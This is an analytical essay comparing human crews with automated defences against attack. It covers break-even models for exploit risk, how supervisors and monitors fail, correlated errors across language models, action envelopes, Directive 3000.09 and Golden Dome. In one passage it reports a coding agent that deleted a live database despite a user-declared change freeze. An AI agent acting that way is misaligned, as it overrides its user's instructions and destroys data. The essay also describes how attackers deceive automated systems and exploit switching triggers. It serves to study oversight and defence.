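A crew succeeds if it decides within the decision window and chooses correctly. The probability of this is

t_h × c_h

where t_h is the chance that people decide in time and c_h is the chance that a timely decision is correct. For an unsupervised machine, the probability is

t_a × [(1 − e) × c_a + e × c_x]

Here t_a is the chance that the machine acts in time, and e is the chance that the attacker has an exploit and uses it. The machine's accuracy is c_a without the exploit and c_x with it.

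Suppose the crew and the machine are equally accurate in normal conditions (c_h = c_a = 0.9), the machine almost always acts in time (t_a = 0.98), and an exploit cuts its accuracy to 0.2. The machine's chance of success is then 0.882 − 0.686e. Setting this equal to the crew's chance gives the break-even point.

| People decide in time | Crew's success rate | Automation is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|
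| 50% | 45% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.04 |

If people are late half the time, automation is worthwhile even against an attacker who is more likely than not to have an exploit, but if they are late only one time in 20, a 4 percent chance of an exploit cancels the benefit.

The second result is sensitive to human accuracy. If deception or poor preparation reduced c_h from 0.9 to 0.8, the break-even point in the last row would rise from 0.04 to 0.18. Poor preparation was part of the problem on USS Gettysburg. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment there.

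The value of e also tends to rise while a system stays in service unchanged. If each raid gave the attacker a 2 percent chance of finding an exploit, the chance that the attacker had found one after n raids would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This chance would reach 0.04 after about two raids and 0.63 after about 50.

### Adding a supervisor

Now suppose a supervisor catches a share r of the machine's errors and replaces each with the right decision in time. The machine's errors make up 0.1 + 0.7e of its decisions, so its chance of success becomes

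0.98 × [1 − (1 − r) × (0.1 + 0.7e)]

The table shows the value of e below which supervised automation beats a crew deciding for itself.

| Share of errors caught (r) | People in time 50% | People in time 80% | People in time 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | always better | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | always better | always better | 0.59 |

Supervision moves the break-even point a lot. But high values of r are least plausible in the 50 percent column, because a crew that misses half its deadlines when deciding for itself would have to notice and correct the machine's error in the same amount of time.

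The table also assumes that the supervisor catches ordinary errors and exploited ones equally often, but a decoy that fools the machine may fool the supervisor too. If the supervisor caught half of the ordinary errors and none of the exploited ones, the break-even point in the 95 percent column would be 0.10 instead of 0.22. It would fall by about the same amount if the supervisor caught half of all errors but also reversed 5 percent of the machine's correct decisions.

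A machine can save the supervisor time by referring only the cases in which its confidence is low. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested a small, fast model trained to imitate a slower "teacher" in a computer game. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the model would have handled 90.8 percent of 30,385 situations alone, agreeing with the teacher in 98.4 percent of them. It agreed with the teacher in 96.1 percent of all situations, which implies agreement in only about 73 percent of the cases it would refer. Those cases contained around 63 percent of all the disagreements, so a supervisor who saw only those cases could not raise r above 0.63.

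These figures come from recorded situations in which nobody was trying to deceive the model. An attacker would look for cases that the model gets wrong confidently and never refers to a human, as happened with some of the altered stop signs.

People also make more mistakes when more cases are referred to them, because they are busier. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) therefore treats the operator's rates of correct detections and false alarms as functions of workload, and has the machine account for them when choosing which cases to refer. In the simple model, r would fall as the number of referrals rose.

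*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own choice were faster than those who saw it afterwards, but followed wrong suggestions more often. This held with and without time pressure.

Supervisors may also become less effective when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that people mostly become more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern.

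If supervision worked the same way, r would fall from 0.93 to 0.70. In the 95 percent column, automation would then be better only when e was below about 0.46, instead of always. But rare attacks would presumably also affect a crew making its own decisions, lowering c_h, so this is only partly an argument against automation.

### False engagements in quiet periods

The model so far covers only attacks, but most of what a defence encounters is harmless. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a fuller test for tasks that involve detecting failures. It compares the expected value of using a person or a machine, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefit or harm of each outcome, and how often real failures occur.

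Suppose an air-defence battery tracks 1,000 harmless aircraft a day. Its automatic mode makes one more false engagement per 100,000 harmless tracks than its crew would, or one extra every 100 days. Suppose also that the attacker has no exploit, which favours automation. If the crew responds in time to half of attacks, automation stops an extra 0.432 attacks per incoming attack (0.882 − 0.45). If the crew responds in time to 95 percent, automation stops an extra 0.027. The table shows how many times as harmful as a false engagement a missed attack must be for automation to be worthwhile.

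| Frequency of attacks | People in time 50% | People in time 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| One every 100 days | 2.3 | 37 |
| One every 1,000 days | 23 | 370 |

A machine can therefore be well worth using during a campaign of daily raids but a bad choice in peacetime, even if its error rate stays the same.

The Patriot batteries of 2003 also saw far more friendly aircraft than missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If every battery had observed all 41,000 flights, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, with two false engagements, or fewer than one per million. No battery could have seen every flight, so the true rate was higher. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which could reduce false engagements without delaying a response to missiles.

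People make false engagements too. The board recorded a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited by Ding (2026) in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*. Aviation authorities closed the surrounding airspace. Earlier that month, they had closed the airspace over El Paso for a few hours, stranding many travellers, after the border agency used an anti-drone laser without their knowledge. In peacetime, much of the harm from a mistaken or badly coordinated defence can fall on people who were never under threat.

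On computer networks, harmless events outnumber attacks by even more. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small hypothetical network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions. If a detector flags 70 percent of those and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 58 percent of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 percent are genuine, even if it detects every intrusion.

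Axelsson thought an operator would soon learn to ignore alarms like these. An automatic response would keep acting on them, and in the better case 42 of every 100 blocks would hit legitimate activity. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. But waiting uses part of the decision window, so a defender can wait only if the attack is slow enough.

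### When every copy fails together

The average success rate also does not show how failures are distributed. Suppose an enemy attacks ten sites at once, crews decide in time in 80 percent of cases, and e is at its break-even value of 0.24. Crews and machines would each protect about 7.2 sites on average.

If the crews fail independently, the chance that they protect fewer than five sites is about 3 percent. If all ten machines run the same software, one exploit works on all of them. The machines protect an average of 8.8 sites when the attacker has no exploit and about two when the attacker has one. Their chance of protecting fewer than five is about 23 percent. A country that could survive losing three sites but not eight should therefore prefer the crews, although crews and machines protect the same number of sites on average.

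The faulty CrowdStrike update shows how much damage a fault can do when many copies of a program share it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the share of Windows machines affected at less than 1 percent, but many organisations that use CrowdStrike's software run critical services.

Crews do not always fail independently either. They may have learned the same drill, use the same faulty equipment or see the same false picture over a data link. They can reinforce one another's mistakes, as the Patriot crews did in Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. If a shared false picture misled every crew in one attack out of ten, and at least six of the ten sites were lost each time, the chance of protecting fewer than five sites would be at least 10 percent rather than 3 percent.

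Buying different products for different sites would help if the products had different weaknesses, but evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer could easily choose two such products believing they were independent.

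*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence, because unpredictable events produce correlated errors even when forecasters share no flaw. For example, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Neither study involved an attacker or a defence system. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a useful audit has to measure how similarly the models behave and check whether that similarity predicts the type of failure that matters. For defences, that would mean testing exploits developed against one product on the others.

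Using the same system everywhere can be a disadvantage even if no attacker exploits it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a group's decisions can get worse when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. The paper is about decisions such as hiring and lending, but air defence has a rough parallel. Two batteries that rank threats identically may both fire at the first threat and leave the second alone unless a data link coordinates them.

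### Comparing the six options

Each of Chiment's other five options changes different terms in the model.

| Option | What it can improve | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier detection | t_h and t_a, by lengthening the window; r, if the supervisor gets more time | c_h, if the data overwhelm analysts |
| 2. More analysts | c_h, and c_a if the machine uses their assessments | t_h, if extra analysis takes longer |
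| 3. Automation | Replaces t_h with the higher t_a | Exposes the defender to e and c_x |
| 4. More decision-makers | t_h when many attacks arrive at once; c_h, through fewer rushed decisions | t_h, if an attacker disrupts their communications |
| 5. Better training | t_h and c_h under heavy load; r | t_h and c_h later, if burnout drives out experienced people |
| 6. Defences prepared in advance | Adds a chance p that the attack fails whatever anyone decides | p itself falls if attackers plan around the defences |

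Whether it is better to reduce late decisions or wrong ones depends on which are more common. If people are in time half the time and 90 percent accurate, halving the number of late decisions raises success from 45 to 67.5 percent, while halving the number of wrong ones raises it only to 47.5 percent. If they are equally accurate but in time 95 percent of the time, halving wrong decisions helps more, giving 90.3 percent success compared with 87.8 percent for halving late ones.

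Earlier detection or extra decision-makers could also weaken the case for automation. If they raised t_h from 50 to 80 percent, the break-even value of e would fall from 0.63 to 0.24. A defender who can afford a radar aircraft may therefore need an automatic mode less. Training raises the crew's success rate but also improves r, so it helps both sides of the comparison.

Prepared defences, such as a hardened shelter or a backup server, do not change the break-even point because they help equally whether a human or a machine fails. But they reduce the number of attacks for which the decision matters. If they defeated half of the attacks that got past the active defence, automation would prevent half as many losses. In the earlier example with one attack every 100 days, a missed attack would have to do 4.6 or 74 times as much harm as a false engagement to justify automation, instead of 2.3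 or 37 times.

### Which inputs a defender can measure

Defenders can measure t_h and t_a in exercises and from system logs, though only for the kinds of attack they have rehearsed. They can estimate c_h and c_a from cases with known answers. The rate of false engagements is harder to estimate because they are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a machine makes fewer than one false engagement per 100,000 harmless tracks, testers need about 300,000 such tracks without a single one. At 1,000 tracks a day, that takes 300 days. Replaying recorded tracks is much faster, but old recordings may not resemble the traffic in the next war.

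They can measure r by inserting known errors into a supervisor's normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies planted cases as a way to help people miss fewer rare targets, so the same tests might improve r as well as measure it. However, supervisors who know they are being tested may be unusually attentive, and missing a planted error does not risk letting a real missile through.

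To estimate c_x, a defender can test known exploits. Published success rates for attacks on classifiers range from a few percent to 100 percent, depending on the conditions. Unknown exploits matter more. A team hired to attack the system can prove that an exploit exists, but if it finds none, an enemy with more time may still succeed.

Nobody can measure e directly, because it depends on what an enemy knows and when the enemy chooses to use it. A defender can still calculate the break-even value and judge whether e is likely to be above or below it. If the break-even value is 0.63, a rough judgement may be enough. If it is 0.04, the defender would have to tell a 2 percent chance of an exploit from a 6 percent chance, and no available test or intelligence source is likely to be that precise.

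## Where the human decision can be placed

A defender who cannot tell how likely an enemy is to have an exploit can still limit the damage an exploit would do. People usually do this by deciding before an attack which actions a machine may take alone, how many it may take and for how long.

### The action envelope

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calls this kind of authorisation an action envelope. An accountable person defines a class of actions and sets limits on them. Within those limits the machine acts at its own speed, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the limits needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the machine may not act.

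Ghanem, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote the framework for software security. The maximum autonomy it allows an action depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether a competent person would have time to review the action, whether something independent of the machine can check the result, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs.

| Action | Most autonomy allowed | Condition |
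|---|---|---|
| Sort and rank alerts | Machine acts alone, with no live supervision | The ranking changes nothing on the network |
| Block a source of traffic | Machine acts alone within the envelope | Blocks expire by themselves; a rate limit applies |
| Isolate a working computer | Machine acts alone within the envelope | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Install a machine-written repair | Machine acts alone within the envelope | A few computers get it first; failed repairs reverse automatically |
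| Run attack tests on a live system | A person approves each target | There is a time limit, and someone can halt the test |
| Change the envelope | People decide | – |

Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that can be undone does limited harm. Ghanem gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived in a snapshot. The vendor then made the separation of test and live data automatic, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Because the agent had ignored an instruction, the vendor took away its ability to repeat the mistake. An envelope likewise has to be enforced by something the machine cannot override.

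The arrangement also gives reviewers more time for each case. If a system takes 30 actions a minute, one reviewer has two seconds for each when approving all of them, and 40 seconds when checking one in 20. Ghanem hypothesises that sampling will catch more errors than approval at high volumes, but reports no experiment.

In the break-even model, an envelope reduces the harm from each error but leaves the chance of an exploit unchanged, because it does not make the machine harder to fool. The envelope is a fixed rule, so an attacker who learns it can look for harmful actions that it permits.

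### Limits, expiry and fallback

Rate limits cap the number of mistakes. In the earlier example, an exploit caused 96 wrong actions in the four minutes before a supervisor stopped the system. If the envelope had allowed at most 20 actions in any ten minutes, the exploit would have caused about 16. But in a real attack that called for 120 correct actions in four minutes, the same limit would make 100 of them wait for a person. An attacker could also use up the allowance with harmless provocations before starting the real attack. Reserving part of the allowance for the most important machines would make this harder.

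Expiry limits how long mistakes last. A system that wrongly blocks 24 addresses a minute would block 11,520 during an eight-hour night. If each block expired after 30 minutes, no more than 720 would be blocked at once. Genuine attackers would also regain access after half an hour, so expiry works better against a brief flood of traffic than against a patient intruder.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update, limits the damage from changes to the decision logic, especially if the system restores the old version when something breaks. It catches ordinary faults well but works less well against an enemy who recognises the trial stage and waits for the full release before using an exploit.

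The designers also have to choose what the system does when the supervisor does not answer or the communications link fails, either of which an attacker may be able to cause. If an air-defence system holds fire when it loses contact, an attacker can disarm it by jamming the link. If it switches to firing automatically, jamming removes the supervisor who could stop it from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire suits an airport in peacetime, but a commander expecting a mass missile attack might reasonably choose automatic fire.

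Ghanem also wants the system's off switch to be separate from the models that run it, since an attacker who has misled the models may have misled every check that depends on them. A simple watchdog program could halt the system, for example by stopping all automatic isolation once 5 percent of a company's computers are offline. A person would still have to choose that threshold and be accountable for it.

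### Computers, alarms and interceptors

The evidence a machine needs before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting prevents harm b when the threat is real and causes harm c when it is not, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat exceeds

c ÷ (b + c).

If isolating an office computer for half an hour costs $500 in lost work and a successful intrusion would cost $50,000, an automated defence should isolate the computer when the chance of an intrusion is above about 1 percent. If a false engagement by an interceptor would do five times as much harm as letting a real threat through, the defender needs to be about 83 percent sure that the target is a threat before engaging it.

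An attacker can very easily trigger a threshold of 1 percent, and so provoke low-impact, reversible actions. Each provocation does little damage, but hundreds in a day could disrupt a company as badly as an intrusion. Reversing an action also may not undo its effects. Reconnecting a hospital computer takes moments, but a patient may already have suffered because doctors could not see a test result.

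A civil alarm is a reversible action against a physical threat. In Israel, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without a person involved. Gopalaswamy and Dant attribute this to rules that officials wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. A false alarm sends people to shelters, which is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, but usually much less harmful than no alarm during a real attack.

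Even an alarm needs a cancellation procedure prepared in advance. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had no procedure for cancelling a false alert. An automatic system that sent a false alert would have had the same problem if it had no tested way to cancel it.

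The framework fits interceptors badly. A launch does not qualify for the envelope as a reversible action, because nobody can undo a hit on a friendly aircraft. It could still qualify if an independent check, such as a different type of sensor, confirmed the target. Without that check, the machine is not allowed to fire, and a person probably cannot make an informed decision in the ten seconds available against the fast missile in the earlier example. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often cannot be reversed.

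Some steps in an engagement are reversible. A machine can turn on a radar, point a launcher, send a radio warning and sound the ship's alarm without hurting anyone, which lets the person concentrate on the decision to launch. The crew of the Coontz took several such steps before the Iraqi pilot had done anything hostile. However, turning on a radar can reveal the ship's position.

A launch is partly reversible if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight. In the earlier example, the interceptor needs ten seconds to reach its target. If the machine launches at the last possible moment and a person can abort until two seconds before impact, the person gains eight seconds, for a total of nearly 18. That is enough for the 15-second check that did not fit before. Each abort wastes an interceptor, which a defender as short of Patriots as Ukraine could hardly spare, and an attacker could use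 decoys to provoke these launches. The abort command also has to get through, and the crew of USS Gettysburg did not respond to calls to cease fire.

### Attacks on the switch

Under the plan that General Guetlein outlined on 14 September 2026, Golden Dome would move from full human approval in peacetime towards automation as a threat grows.

Interceptors in orbit have little time to act because they are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. If the engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites need 45 seconds to confirm a launch, an interceptor 500 km away that flies at 4 km per second leaves ten seconds for the decision. Halving the distance leaves about 72 seconds but requires roughly four times as many interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, each within reach of several interceptors, and see no time for a person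 to decide on each shot.

They ask who would move this slider between human and automatic control, which engagements the system would refuse, and how it would treat a track that could be either a launch or debris. They see these as questions of authority, which nuclear command has settled through doctrine and law, not software. Ghanem's framework is consistent with this view, since it always reserves changes to the envelope for people.

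If the slider moves automatically, an attacker can exploit its trigger. The trigger could be set at the point where there are more tracks than the crew can check in time. A person who needs 15 seconds per track and has a 49-second window can check three missiles arriving together, so four people can check twelve. If the system became automatic only at 20 tracks, an attacker who sent 19 missiles would leave seven unchecked. A trigger at 13 closes that gap, but lets anyone with 13 convincing decoys switch on the automatic mode. The attacker can do this just as friendly aircraft are returning, so the danger is greater than it would seem from the average number of friendly aircraft in the area.

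Harmless events can also move a country towards firing without anyone planning it. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. After a few minutes the operators saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. An automatic trigger based on the first radar track would have fired during those minutes, or at least removed a safeguard.

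Defenders can make the switch to automatic fire harder to abuse by requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as a radar track together with the heat of a large rocket engine. They can also limit automatic fire to objects flying faster than any aircraft, or to a corridor closed to friendly traffic, and let the authority lapse after ten minutes unless a commander renews it. A person can make the switch instead, but that person becomes the target of deception and may act too late, as happened on the Stark, whose gun was still in stand-by when the missiles arrived.

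Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and exercising them long before anyone needs them. They report that the Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to prototype orbital interceptors by 2028. They found no contract award for the rule that connects sensors to interceptors or for testing it, though classified work may exist. They also work in the industry that hopes to do this work, so they have an interest in the remedy, but their question about the slider is still a good one.

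### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such systems is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition also covers systems that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

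Both kinds must allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the directive does not define "appropriate". People can exercise this judgement before the moment of firing. For example, a commander might decide where, when and against what to activate a system, which is very close to setting an action envelope.

Under the directive, testing must give enough confidence that a system works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, and systems containing AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The definition of failure covers spoofing and decoys, so a weapon that an enemy tricks into an unintended engagement has failed even if its software worked as written. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get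 further instructions. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the system quickly.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved system needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

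Some defensive systems, such as Phalanx, are exempt from this senior review, though they must still pass ordinary testing and legal review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel (equipment, not people) to protect crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption is understandable because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for approvals, and navies have used such weapons for decades. But attackers create time pressure and saturation deliberately, so the exemption applies where deception is particularly likely. The limit to materiel would not have saved the Tornado either, because the Patriot crew thought they were firing at a missile.

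An operator-supervised system must let people end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If a missile crosses Phalanx's range in under two seconds, an operator can stop the gun but can hardly prevent the first burst. How well supervision works therefore depends on the engagement as well as the equipment.

It is unclear whether the exemption would cover Golden Dome. The exemption extends to networked defence by weapons that are not at the protected site, but it also refers to local defence, and a shield in orbit over a whole country is hard to describe as local. The directive doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that isolates military computers.

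### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year after that. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but the memorandum sets no standard for how quickly that action must be possible.

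There was no public sign of a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have changed its practice or prepared a new text without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders could not easily detect such a change.

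A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident, because the host country could then restrict American bases or overflights. A single misdirected missile might achieve more politically than a raid could, without the adversary having to fight. The letter cites no case of an adversary attempting this. Among other things, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk, and he requested answers by 26 June.

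The Pentagon says that people remain in control. An unnamed official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official said that the operator and the chain of command bear responsibility.

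That is looser than the usual meaning of the phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 text does not use the phrase either, and it expressly provides for weapons that fire without further approval while an operator watches. The official may have meant that a person always activates the system and is responsible for it. If so, a machine could choose every target in a raid without contradicting the Pentagon's assurance.

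Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update and later co-wrote the aircraft identification experiment on automation bias, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require human judgement over the use of force by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", again without defining them. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which could help reveal how often enemies provoke such incidents.

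The definition of a weapon system may matter as much as the approvals. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the Pentagon would review Golden Dome's decision software as well as its interceptors. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update of the existing terms.

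### Faster people

Another way to save time, and one of Chiment's alternatives to automation, is to give more people the authority to act. At Langley in 2023, nobody had permission to do anything about the drones. The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* addresses this by giving base commanders more freedom to protect their sites. A commander on the spot may decide in minutes what would take a distant headquarters hours, and this gives an attacker no software to study.

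The Pentagon has also put pressure on officials who approve equipment. A directive of 28 September 2026 requires them to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It mostly concerns safety reviews, radio frequencies and other steps before a system enters service, not decisions to fire. A corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

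Slow approvals leave bases undefended, and recording them makes that problem visible. But if officials know that every refusal is recorded and a hasty approval may not be, they have a reason to approve. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this kind of pressure from a deadline set by the threat. Also recording approvals that later caused harm would make the incentives more even.

People also have to write the envelopes, check them and revise them each year. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Other offices do much of the testing, so this office's staffing is a limited measure of the department's capacity.

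### Rules outside the United States

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single government can block a text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons.

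The European Union's AI Act goes further for civilian systems. It requires designers of high-risk AI systems to let people oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. Ghanem notes that the Act also requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the American directive does not mention by name. But the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A military agent that defends computer networks would therefore fall outside both the Act and the American directive.

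### Responses to influence campaigns

Online platforms already let machines act first on a large scale, and European law requires a human decision afterwards if a user complains. Under the Digital Services Act, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to challenge the removal of a post. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

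YouTube's experience in 2020 gives some idea of what this later check can achieve. When the pandemic kept human reviewers at home, the company relied more on automatic removal and accepted that it would take down some harmless videos. It removed more than 11 million videos between April and June. Users appealed against fewer than 3 percent of the removals, and YouTube restored about half of those videos, or at most about 170,000. In the previous three months it had restored a quarter of the videos appealed. Nobody knows how many videos were wrongly removed but never appealed. The figures cover every type of rule violation, and influence campaigns would be only a small part of them.

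Appeals are of limited use when timing matters. In October 2020, three weeks before the American presidential election, Facebook reduced the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers, and Twitter blocked links to it. Both companies were worried about foreign operations using hacked material. Twitter dropped the block within two days, and its chief executive said the block had been wrong. Facebook's chief executive later said the story was not Russian disinformation and the company should not have demoted it. People made these decisions, but an automatic restriction would have had the same problem, because lifting a restriction does not recover the reach a story lost while it was in force.

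A milder step is for the platform to slow a post's spread while a person reviews it. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a post, its audience doubles every half hour, and review takes three hours. By the end of the review, the audience reaches 64,000 if the platform does nothing, but only about 2,800 if it slows sharing so that the audience doubles every two hours. Slowing the spread means that a false story does much less damage before the review is finished, while a true story that isn't urgent can recover most of its audience later.

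An attacker could also exploit automatic slowing by promoting an opponent's genuine post with obviously fake accounts, so that the platform mistakes it for part of an influence campaign and slows it down. A better automatic response would be to discount the fake accounts' activity and leave the post alone, with a person deciding on anything stronger. Governments face a harder choice when they publicly accuse a foreign state, because they cannot easily take the accusation back. They also rarely need to make it within minutes, so they would gain little from automating the decision.

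### Losing the race or giving up judgement

The best argument against approval steps is that they may add delay without adding judgement. An officer with two seconds per track can only agree with the machine or let the missile through. Attackers can also target the approval step by flooding the approver with decoys, jamming the link or striking when a console is unattended. Machines can perform well without human intervention, at least on suitable tasks. Ghanem cites a 2025 DARPA contest in which automated systems, with human help forbidden, found 54 of 63 flaws planted in real software. A rule set in advance is also a human decision, and engineers, lawyers and commanders can debate and test it in a way that is impossible during a raid.

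But an attacker chooses the conditions of the attack and can create the speed and confusion that justify acting without approval, in a situation the rule's designers may not have foreseen. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the sensors. Petrov considered what the enemy would be trying to achieve, which the warning system did not take into account.

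Petrov had minutes to decide, though, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Nobody was trying to deceive him, either. An enemy who knew he expected a real first strike to involve many missiles could have begun with only five.

Exercises could show which argument applies to a particular defence. Crews would work within the real decision window, with decoys and friendly aircraft mixed in. Testers would count how often people changed the machine's choice and how often they were right to. If a crew corrected no more errors than it introduced, requiring its approval would only add delay. If it caught many of the planted deceptions, removing that requirement would weaken the defence against deception. The same crew might well add nothing against a missile that leaves ten seconds to respond but help a good deal against one that leaves 49.
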